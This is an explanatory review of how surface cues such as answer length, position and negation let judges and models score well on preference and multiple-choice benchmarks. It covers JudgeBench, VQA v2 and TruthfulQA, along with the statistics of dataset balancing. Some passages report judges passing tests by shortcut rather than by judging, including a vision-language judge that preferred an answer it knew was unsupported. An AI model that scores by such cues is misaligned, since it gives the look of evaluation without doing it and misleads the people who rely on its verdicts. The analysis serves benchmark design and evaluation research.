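# Length and answer balance in preference benchmarks

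## What preference benchmarks test and how a judge can pass without judging

A preference benchmark is a set of items for testing judges. Each item has a question, two or more answers, and a gold label that marks which answer the benchmark counts as better. A judge is whatever compares or scores the answers: a person, a program or, in most current work, a large language model that reads the answers in a prompt and replies with a verdict. The judge's accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the gold label.

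*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt in which the judge is given a news article and two summaries and must choose the better summary by replying only "Summary 0" or "Summary 1". Other versions let the judge declare a tie, or distinguish a tie between good answers from one between bad answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. Answer B gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. Human annotators preferred answer A, which gives no name, because none is visible in the picture. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) acting as judge chose B, the fuller answer. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the picture does not reveal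 the name.

A judge that favors longer answers would score well on a benchmark where the longer answer is usually also the right one. Length is then a surface cue, a feature that predicts the gold label but isn't what the benchmark is meant to test. Length is the easiest surface cue to measure, but an answer's position in the prompt is also one, and formatting can be.

### What the scores are for

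Benchmarks such as *JudgeBench* (2024), which contains 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, help developers choose a model to stand in for human raters.

Preference benchmarks also test reward models, which learn from preference data to give each answer a numerical score. Developers then train a chat model to produce high-scoring answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or they generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). On a benchmark pair, the reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the first benchmark for reward models was RewardBench, with 2,985 prompts across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

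The evidence is mixed on how well such accuracy predicts usefulness. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores produce larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top models and results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), one group of nine reward models has benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but the chat models trained with them all score between 59.5 and 60.7. A benchmark without shortcuts can therefore still predict little about usefulness. Shortcuts are a more basic problem because they let a judge score well without judging the answers.

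Judges also rank chat models. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training from preference pairs, describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as having a language model compare two chat models' responses to each of 805 prompts, with the sides assigned at random. The ranking comes from the judge's verdicts, with no gold label to check them against, so any bias in those verdicts affects the ranking directly.

### Why the better answer is so often the longer one

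Gold labels come from several sources. The three preference datasets used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) each have a different one. In WebGPT, human annotators compared answers to open questions. In Stack, the label is based on the number of upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a model wrote the better and the worse answer under different instructions, for instance with a request for unhelpful output added to produce the worse one, so the label required no comparison. JudgeBench bases its labels on checking the answers against known solutions.

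Singhal and colleagues then applied a length-only rule, which always picks the longer answer. If there are no ties in length, the rule's accuracy equals the winner-longer share, the fraction of pairs in which the answer labelled better is also the longer one. The rule scored 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, against 50% for guessing. These margins are modest, and the largest is on RLCD, where the labels did not come from human judgments.

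Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 commonly used preference datasets. They attribute this to human annotators, who tend to prefer detail. This probably explains only part of the pattern, because they describe one dataset as taking its preferred answers from GPT-4 and another as taking its labels from a reward model. The finding also compares the lengths of chosen and rejected answers as groups, so it doesn't show how often the chosen answer in a pair is the longer one.

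People have good reasons to prefer longer answers. Hu and colleagues found that the amount of information in an answer, measured as entropy, rises with its word count, so length is sometimes a sign of quality. People may also favour length for its own sake. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation across languages and cultures, found that both human and model evaluators slightly favoured the longer answer, and that humans did so a little more. The preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words.

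### The controls

Designers have three ways to deal with length, and two to deal with position or with a favoured verdict.

| Control | What holds in the benchmark | Shortcut it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average length | Better and worse answers have the same mean length over the whole set | A general lean towards long answers |
| Balanced direction | The better answer is the longer one in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half | The length-only rule |
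| Near-equal length | The two answers in every pair have about the same length | Any use of a visible difference in length |
| Answer balance | Each possible verdict (A or B, yes or no) is correct equally often | Giving the same verdict every time |
| Order swap | Each pair appears twice, with the answers in opposite positions | Choosing by position |

The length controls are easy to confuse, but they are not equivalent. If the better answer is 10 words longer in three pairs and 30 words shorter in a fourth, the average lengths are equal, but the length-only rule, which picks the longer answer, still gets three of the four pairs right. Equal averages cancel this advantage only for a judge whose chance of choosing the longer answer rises in strict proportion to the length gap, and there is no reason to expect that of a real judge.

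If the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, a judge that always picks the longer answer scores 50%. A rule that also uses the size of the length difference may still score higher. Suppose the better answer is 200 words longer in half the pairs and 20 words shorter in the rest. A judge that picks the longer answer when the difference is large and the shorter one when it is small is right every time. Singhal and colleagues prevented this in their training data by grouping pairs by length difference, in bins of 10 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and discarding pairs from each bin until the longer answer was the better one in half of those left.

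Requiring near-equal length limits the length difference within each pair. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of how models judge summaries, keeps only human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words and instructs the competing models to write 100 words. The better answer can still usually be the longer or the shorter one. If it were one word longer in every pair, a word-counting program would score 100%, though a language model would hardly detect the difference.

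Answer balancing addresses a cruder shortcut, always choosing the same position. If the first answer is correct in 60% of pairs, a judge that always replies "first" scores 60%, but only 50% after balancing. Balancing doesn't show which individual verdicts depended on position, so the designer also needs to swap the order of the answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the usual procedure as calling the judge twice, with the answers reversed the second time, and recording a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

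Judges differ in which position they favour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most of its model judges favoured the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude-Haiku-4.5 chose the second-placed summary both times for 794 pairs and the first-placed summary both times for one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also favoured the second position, but much more weakly, by 68 pairs to 38.

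Sensitivity to answer order can limit a judge's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one set, WP-Bench, when the two answers were swapped. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is right, so the judge's accuracy averaged over both orders could not exceed about 60.7% (21.3% plus half of 78.7%), even if all its consistent verdicts were correct.

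Neither of these controls accounts for length. A judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in both orders, so it looks perfectly consistent.

### The arithmetic of a shortcut

Suppose a judge recognises the better answer from its content on a fraction k of the pairs, and picks the longer answer on all the others. Let s be the winner-longer share. The judge is right on all of the first group and on a fraction s of the second, so that

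accuracy = k + (1 − k)s.

With k = 0.4 and s = 0.7, accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. On a set with balanced direction, s = 0.5 and accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, a drop of 12 points with no change in the judge's skill. A judge with k = 0, which recognises nothing, gets the same 70% on the set with s = 0.7. Scores from the two sets cannot be compared unless s is known for both.

A high winner-longer share also narrows the gap between judges' scores, which makes the benchmark less useful for choosing between them. Two judges whose values of k differ by 0.2 score 10 points apart when s is 0.5, but only 6 points apart when s is 0.7.

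The formula assumes that length is unrelated to which pairs the judge knows. Suppose s = 0.7 and the judge knows 40 of 100 pairs, so the formula gives an accuracy of 82%. If the longer answer is better in all 40 known pairs, it is better in only 30 of the other 60, and accuracy is 70%. If the known pairs instead include all 30 in which the shorter answer is better, the longer answer is better in every remaining pair, and accuracy is 100%. The relevant s is the one among the pairs the judge does not know, which a benchmark's designer normally cannot observe.

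Real judges also don't fit the simple formula exactly. Zou and colleagues ran a similar test on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of image questions, using informativeness (how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply) instead of length as the cue. In the original set, the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs, and the stronger judges scored above 65%. The researchers then removed pairs until the cue pointed to the worse answer in half of those left, and accuracy dropped to around 55%. GPT-4o's results show why accuracy fell. It was right on 85.3% of the pairs where the cue pointed to the better answer and 26.3% of those where it pointed to the worse one, for an equally weighted average of 55.8%. Under the simple formula the first figure would have been 100%, so GPT-4o followed the cue often but not always.

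### A cue in the data and a bias in the judge

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour the longer answer beyond what its content warrants. The winner-longer share, s, is a property of the dataset, and either can exist without the other. On a set with s = 0.7, a flawless judge that ignores length will still pick the longer answer 70% of the time, because the longer answer is better in 70% of the pairs.

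*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for reward models. Measuring length bias by comparing the average scores of long and short answers mixes the effect of length with that of anything else that accompanies length in the data. *RATE* approximates the effect of changing only an answer's length. A language model rewrites each answer to alter the attribute being studied, such as length, and then rewrites the result to change it back. The method compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so incidental changes, such as corrected typos, appear in both and tend to cancel.

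One experiment used a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a film review is positive and hardly at all to its length. The researchers selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The simple comparison of averages showed a growing effect of length, while the double-rewrite estimate correctly stayed near zero, since the classifier had not changed. On actual reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger length effects than the rewrites did, which suggests that some reported length bias comes from a length cue in the evaluation data rather than from the models.

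Some of the length bias is certainly in the judges, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds it in recent multimodal models. Length controls on a benchmark change how often choosing the longer answer is correct, but they don't change the judge, which has the same bias when someone uses it to rank chat models. Balancing the lengths in a judge's training data isn't a reliable fix either. When Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on length-balanced pairs, the correlation between score and length on WebGPT went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

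A judge may also be biased toward something that tends to come with length, rather than toward length itself. On Zou and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o did 59.0 points better when the more informative answer was the right one. When they built a version in which the two answers in each pair were nearly equal in length, the gap was still 44.6 points.

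## Balancing the answers: visual question answering and TruthfulQA

The problem of answer balance predates language-model judges. A well-documented early case comes from visual question answering, where a program answers a question about a picture, usually in a word or two. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million human answers. They expected success to require a detailed understanding of the image, but many of the questions turned out to be easy to guess without that understanding.

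### Two images for one question

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* how often a program can answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. "Tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is right 87% of the time. This is partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when the image had one.

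The answer is "yes" for 98% of the dataset's questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". A program could therefore score well from the opening words alone, even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the dataset. To prevent this, Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers question by question. Their dataset, VQA v2, gives most questions two similar images with different answers. A program that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at most one right.

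Paid online workers chose the second image from the 24 images most similar to the original. They saw the question and its answer, and picked an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image, and their most common reply became the correct answer.

The workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for instance when a question asked for the color of a banana and every banana was yellow. Those questions stayed in the dataset without a second image. For about 9% of questions, the new image had the same most common answer as the old one. VQA v2 is therefore much more balanced than the original, but not completely balanced.

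Goyal and colleagues tested existing models on both versions, and then retrained them on the same amount of balanced data.

| Model | Original questions | Balanced questions | Balanced questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most common answer | 27.4% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Sees only the question | 48.2% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57.1% | 50.3% | 51.9% |
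| Winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 60.4% | 54.2% | 56.1% |

The researchers took the fall in accuracy as evidence that the models had learned to guess from the question. Models that see images may also have lost accuracy because telling two similar pictures apart is harder, but that can't explain why the question-only model lost 6.8 points. The challenge winner's accuracy also fell most on yes/no questions, where guessing is easiest, from 81.2% to 70.4%.

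Guessing had probably also hidden differences between models. The top four systems in the 2016 challenge scored within 0.15 points of each other on the original yes/no questions, but were up to 7 points apart on questions with other kinds of answer. The formula for shortcut accuracy in the previous section predicts this kind of narrowing.

Pairing also allows a stricter score, which counts a pair only if the model is right about both images. A program that ignores the image gives the same answer for both, so it scores zero on pairs whose correct answers differ. Hierarchical Co-attention, with an accuracy of about 50% on single questions, was right about both images in only 13.5% of pairs, and in 17.7% after training on balanced data.

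### Cues in the TruthfulQA options

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Its main task is for models to answer in their own words, but it also has a multiple-choice version with one true option among several false ones. Alex Turner analysed 256 of these questions in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, published under his pen name, TurnTrout (2025).

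He found two cues that work without the question. The first is that an option can't be the only correct answer if it implies another option. If one option says that a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong. The second is that the false options often resemble each other, which favors the odd one out. Always choosing the odd one out scored 73%, against 22.4% for random guessing. Using whichever cue left fewer options, and guessing among those, gave 79.6% in theory. A language model that Turner had apply the cues without seeing the question scored about two thirds. Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical error in Turner's labelling, so the theoretical figure may be slightly too high.

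Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version with two options per question, one true and one false, so there is no odd one out. They chose the false options by hand to express the misconception and kept them similar to the true ones in length and format "where possible".

Evans and colleagues also argue that earlier results are probably valid. The original code scored each option separately, so models could use the cues only once people began showing them all the options at once. Nearly all models also did better on the two-option version than on the old one, which Evans and colleagues take as a sign that the extra options had not helped. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options and only about 22% in Turner's sample of the old version. A model that used the cues to raise its guessing score from 22% to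 45% would still do better on the new version, so the comparison rules out heavy use of the cues but not moderate use.

The two-option version has cues of its own. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on its 790 pairs, using six features of the answer text: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. Without access to the questions, the classifier separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5%, but removing the word count lowered it only to 68.4%, so length added little to what the other features provided.

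Negation is a cue because the questions are about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a misconception is often a denial. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones. Since the cue follows from the subject matter, it is hard to call it just a flaw in the writing. But a model could score well by denying whatever a question suggests, without knowing the facts.

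In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a higher accuracy, 83%, on the two-option version by training a small language model to choose between the options without the question. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge rather than style, since many options are complete statements that a model can recognise as true or false. The six features contain no such knowledge, so 68.9% is the better estimate of how well style alone predicts the answer.

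Namjoo and colleagues then repeatedly dropped the pair from the benchmark that most reinforced the pattern and retrained the classifier, until the classifier did barely better than chance. They then restored any pair they could without pushing the classifier's score above the limit. This left 476 pairs, on which the classifier scored 52.2%.

The pruning changed what the benchmark covers. It kept 78 of the 100 pairs in the category of general misconceptions, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics. It also may not have removed the whole pattern. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedging and length typical of true ones, and then checked every pair themselves. A classifier built on the model Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on these pairs after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned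 one, which is a large improvement but still below chance. The researchers warn that a benchmark may still contain cues even if their six-feature classifier scores low on it.

They also applied the six features to other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, a difference that Turner's collaborator Mark Kurzeja had also noticed. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier ranks the made-up one as more suspect about 97% of the time. Having equal numbers of made-up and accurate answers does not prevent this.

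### Can balancing succeed?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, no single simple feature should predict the label. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic one. For a task with two labels, their condition is

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

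which means that among all the texts containing a given word, each label is equally common. The information then has to come from how words combine.

They also explain why real datasets rarely meet this condition. Suppose people collect examples from a balanced source, but discard each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draw another. Positive examples then make up 1/(2 − r) of the examples containing "amazing". With r = 0.1, that share is 52.6%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't change it.

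More data makes the bias easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times, the share must exceed 1/2 + z/(2√n) to be statistically significant, where z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. This threshold is 58.2% for 100 occurrences and 50.8% for 10,000. The same formula applies to length in a preference benchmark. In a set of 350 pairs, the better answer could be the longer one in 54% of them without the test detecting an imbalance.

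One remedy is to make small edits to existing texts and label the results again. Gardner and colleagues show that this can remove the bias if the edits change the label about half the time, though their proof relies on independence assumptions that they consider unrealistic for edits by people. The practical results fit the theory reasonably well. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the typical word, and almost no words in the edited questions still predicted the answer. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited texts were no better balanced than the originals.

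Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that balancing single words is not enough, because combinations of words can be shortcuts too. The two left-hand columns below show their example, a training set for recognising positive and negative phrases. The right-hand columns extend it.

| Their four phrases | Label | Four more phrases | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
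| very good | positive | good | positive |
| very bad | negative | bad | negative |
| not good | negative | not very good | negative |
| not bad | positive | not very bad | positive |

In the original four phrases, each of the words "good", "bad", "not" and "very" appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a program can get all four right by memorising pairs of words, without learning what "not" does. It would call "not very good" positive, because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it would have to guess at "good" on its own.

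Adding the other four phrases makes this harder. The single words are still balanced, and "very good" and "very bad" now each appear in one positive and one negative phrase. A program that looks up neighbouring pairs can reliably classify only "not good" and "not bad". It has to guess the other six phrases, so it scores 62.5% on average.

In the eight phrases, "not" and "good" together still predict the label, because every phrase that contains both is negative. This is how negation works in these phrases, and it is what the test is supposed to measure. Balancing this combination too would require longer, positive phrases that contain it, and the designer would then have to balance the longer combinations. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that this process ends with no signal. If every combination is balanced up to the length of the longest text, each complete text is equally likely to have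 either label, and no program can score above 50%.

Gardner and colleagues are right that a set can balance every word and still test understanding. But their condition doesn't distinguish combinations of words that are shortcuts from those that express the meaning, so someone has to decide that from knowledge of the task. Length raises the same problem in a preference benchmark because it is sometimes a sign of quality.

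Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn them. This objection is stronger for training data than for tests. Balancing a test doesn't change what a judge has already learned from other data, though it makes the test less like ordinary use.

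Filtering appears to remove some shortcuts but leave others. GoldenSwag is a corrected version of HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose the best ending for a passage. Models prompted with only the endings do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as its designers intended. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model to choose from the endings alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

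Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose making the bias visible instead. They train models on examples where the shortcuts work and test them on examples where the shortcuts fail. Accuracy on the test examples was on average 10 to 32 points lower than with training on the full data, depending on how they identified those examples. A judge benchmark can do something similar without any training by reporting a separate score for pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

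### What equal shares hide

Balancing the verdicts is easy when a judge chooses between answers A and B. The designer can order the answers so that A is correct half the time, without changing the answers themselves, as long as the labels move with them. Reordering can't balance a yes/no task, such as checking whether an answer contains an error. A balanced set for that task needs as many answers with errors as without, though errors may be much rarer in ordinary use.

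Suppose a checker flags 90% of the answers that contain an error (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of those that don't (its specificity). If half of a set of 1,000 answers contain errors, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that contain an error, is 90%.

If only 5% of the answers contain errors, the checker correctly flags 45 of the 50 bad answers, but it also flags 95 of the 950 good ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags are right, a precision of about 32%. For any share p of answers with errors,

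precision = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

Both cases use the same checker, with the same 90% accuracy. Someone who saw only the result on the balanced set could easily expect nine out of ten flags to be right. A benchmark should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, so that users can calculate the precision for their own error rate. That calculation still assumes that errors in the benchmark are about as hard to find as those in ordinary use.

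Accuracy has another weakness on unbalanced sets. When 5% of answers contain errors, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate and beats the checker. Chance-corrected agreement is meant to prevent this. It measures how far a judge's agreement with the gold labels exceeds what their label frequencies would produce by chance:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

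A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The best-known versions, Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, differ in how they calculate expected agreement. For Scott's pi, it is q² + (1 − q)², where q is the average share of "yes" in the two sets of labels. In the example with 5% errors, 5% of the gold labels and 14% of the checker's labels are "yes", so q is 9.5% and expected agreement is 82.8%.

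| | Errors in 50% of answers | Errors in 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Checker's precision | 90% | 32% |
| Checker's Scott's pi | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 50% | 95% |
| Scott's pi of never flagging | −0.33 | −0.03 |

Chandak and colleagues compared ways of grading answers to mathematics problems, using Scott's pi to measure agreement. A large language model that graded answers without seeing the correct one had an agreement of 0.72 with a rule-based check. The same model reached 0.98 when it only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one.

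On a balanced set, chance correction adds little. If the judge also uses both verdicts equally often, Scott's pi is twice the accuracy minus one. Chance correction also doesn't correct for surface cues. If the better answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs and each position holds the better answer half the time, a program that always picks the longer answer has a Scott's pi of 0.4. This counts as real agreement because Scott's pi corrects only for how often each verdict occurs.

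### What is lost with the ties

Human annotators often find two answers equally good. Designers who want two balanced labels may drop those pairs, which simplifies scoring but removes a useful part of the test.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of answers and call 30 of them ties. Two judges are each right on 56 of the other 70 pairs. On the 30 ties, one judge always declares a tie, while the other always picks the longer answer. If the benchmark leaves out the ties, both judges score 80%. If it includes them, the first scores 86% and the second 56%. The difference matters when the judges rank chat models, because the second judge would count every tie as a win for the model with the longer answer.

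Tied pairs are also useful for detecting length bias. If two answers are equally good, a judge that has to choose should pick the longer one about half the time, and a clear departure from that is hard to explain by quality. Dropping ties leaves pairs with a clearer difference in quality, which are probably easier than the comparisons a judge would make in practice.

Picking a random winner for each tie is no better. In the example, a judge that got all 70 clear pairs right would be right on about half of the 30 ties, so it would score 85% on average.

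Forcing a choice may even encourage shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model with no option to abstain is encouraged to guess from surface cues. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its decision all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words. One example doesn't show how common this is, but a benchmark that keeps its ties could measure it for judges by letting them declare a tie and counting how often they still choose a winner on tied pairs.

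## Equal average length: JudgeBench and length-ratio limits

The mildest control for length is equal average length. *JudgeBench* got this as a by-product of how it made its pairs, and drew a strong conclusion from it.

### Two answers from one model

JudgeBench is meant to test whether judges can tell right answers from wrong ones on questions too hard for crowdsourced annotators. It argues that an answer should first follow the instructions and then be correct, and that style should matter only if both answers meet those conditions. It also argues that people may instead favour the longer or more plausible-sounding answer on hard questions, so human votes would make poor gold labels.

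JudgeBench draws on existing question sets that come with known solutions and a program for checking answers. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered each question several times. JudgeBench keeps only the questions that GPT-4o got sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for each. Of the 350 pairs, 154 are on general knowledge (from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions), 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

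Some answers had failed the program's check only because of their format, so judges could have used format rather than correctness to choose between answers. The designers therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check each solution regardless of format, and dropped the answers where its verdict differed from the program's.

JudgeBench takes the correct and incorrect answers to each question from the same model, although using two models would have been simpler. Models differ in wording, layout and usual length, so a judge comparing answers from two models could pick the stronger model's style without checking the answer. Judges also tend to favour answers they wrote themselves. Two answers by the same model to the same question share most of these traits.

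Even a small difference in style can matter. While studying how reward models react to small changes in their input, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed in *reWordBench* that every correct answer in RewardBench's mathematics pairs puts the final result in a box, while every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%.

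Using one model to write both answers removes differences between authors, but wrong answers could still be systematically longer or shorter than right ones. A wrong answer may be longer because the model rambled when it could not solve the problem, or shorter because it skipped the step that would have exposed the mistake.

### What the averages leave open

Correct answers in JudgeBench average 562.29 tokens and incorrect ones 561.16, a difference of 0.2%. JudgeBench concludes that its method "effectively mitigates length bias" and removes length as a confounding factor.

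A length-only rule can score above chance even when correct and incorrect answers have the same average length, because a few large gaps can cancel many small ones. If the correct answer is 10 tokens longer in eight of ten pairs and 40 tokens shorter in the other two, the averages are equal, but always picking the longer answer scores 80%.

More generally, suppose the correct answer is longer in a fraction s of the pairs, by a tokens on average, and shorter in the rest, by b tokens on average. The difference between the two averages is then

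s·a − (1 − s)·b,

which is zero whenever s = b / (a + b). With a = 10 and b = 40, s is 0.8. Other values of a and b give any share between 0 and 1, so equal averages alone don't limit what the length-only rule can score.

JudgeBench would have the same average lengths if the correct answer were 50 tokens longer in 280 of the 350 pairs and about 194 tokens shorter in the other 70. This could happen if GPT-4o occasionally wrote much longer answers when it couldn't solve a problem. Opposite patterns in different subjects could also cancel out in the averages. If correct answers were 30 tokens longer in the 154 knowledge pairs and 110 tokens shorter in the 42 programming pairs, the two differences would cancel exactly. Choosing the longer answer would then help a judge on knowledge questions and hurt it on programming questions.

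A benchmark's designers should instead report the winner-longer share, overall and by subject. They should also report the distribution of length gaps in each direction, for instance as a median and quartiles, because a judge may react differently to small and large gaps. JudgeBench's analysis of length bias gives only the two averages, but the pairs are public, so anyone can calculate the other figures by counting tokens.

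The reward models' results hint at the share of pairs in which the longer answer is correct. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect them, and Singhal and colleagues found that their scores often rise with length. JudgeBench tested five reward models, which were right on 59.4% to 64.3% of pairs. If the longer answer were correct in 80% of pairs, a reward model that relied heavily on length should have been right on close to 80%. The share is therefore probably well below 80%, unless these reward models respond little to length, but a share of 60% would fit the results.

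### Scores in 2024 and 2026

Judges see each JudgeBench pair twice, with the order swapped. They get credit if they choose the correct answer both times, or choose it once and declare a tie the other time. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that picks an answer at random each time scores about 25%. Mistral-7B, a small model that picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons, scored 7.4%.

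When JudgeBench came out in October 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with one that asked it to write its own answer first. With the second prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, led with 75.4%. JudgeBench describes GPT-4o's 50.9% as no better than random guessing, but 50% is the right baseline only for a judge whose guesses stay the same when the order of the answers changes.

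In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% accuracy on JudgeBench and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original JudgeBench results, because Norman and colleagues used one verdict per pair and left out ties. Under their scoring, GPT-4o-mini reached 67.6%, compared with 50.0% in the original study.

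Answer order probably explains most of that difference. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38.0% of pairs when the order changed. Leaving ties aside, a single verdict on such a pair is right half the time on average, but the original rule gives the pair no credit. Subtracting half the share of changed verdicts from the single-verdict score therefore gives a rough estimate of the score under the original rule.

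| Judge | Accuracy with one verdict per pair | Verdicts that change with the order | Estimated score under the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 2.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 25.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 48.6% |

The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is close to its original score, which suggests that the correction is about right. The correction is only about one point for the two leaders, so they would still be far ahead of every 2024 judge under the original rule. They scored this high even though Norman and colleagues had limited or switched off built-in reasoning in most models that have it.

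Leaving out ties probably raises the leaders' accuracy slightly. On a balanced set without ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.93, but its kappa was 0.841, probably because it declared some ties that the accuracy figure leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher kappa, at 0.875. The pairs have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

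Length can't explain most of the leaders' success. By the formula for shortcut accuracy, a judge that scores 95% recognises the better answer from its content in 90% of pairs if the winner-longer share is 0.5, and in 75% if the share is 0.8. Without knowing the share, it is hard to say how well the leaders judge content. Norman and colleagues also found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 judges, but they measured this on MT-Bench, so it doesn't show whether length helps on JudgeBench.

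### The cost of using one model

JudgeBench can only make pairs from questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to just 347 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell to 233. The method also requires answers that can be checked against a known solution, which rules out essays, advice and much else that people ask chat models for.

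The benchmark's small size seems to matter less. When the designers increased the number of knowledge pairs from 154 to 770, the ranking of the six judges they tested stayed the same.

A greater problem is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on them. Claude scored 44.8% on a set of 270 pairs of its own, while GPT-4o scored 53.9%. A ranking that includes the model that wrote the pairs is therefore unfair to that model.

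Judging these pairs is also closely related to solving the questions. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The match is weaker in programming, where Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Still, a high score on JudgeBench may largely mean that the judge can answer the questions itself. That ability is useful for checking mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how the judge would compare two stories.

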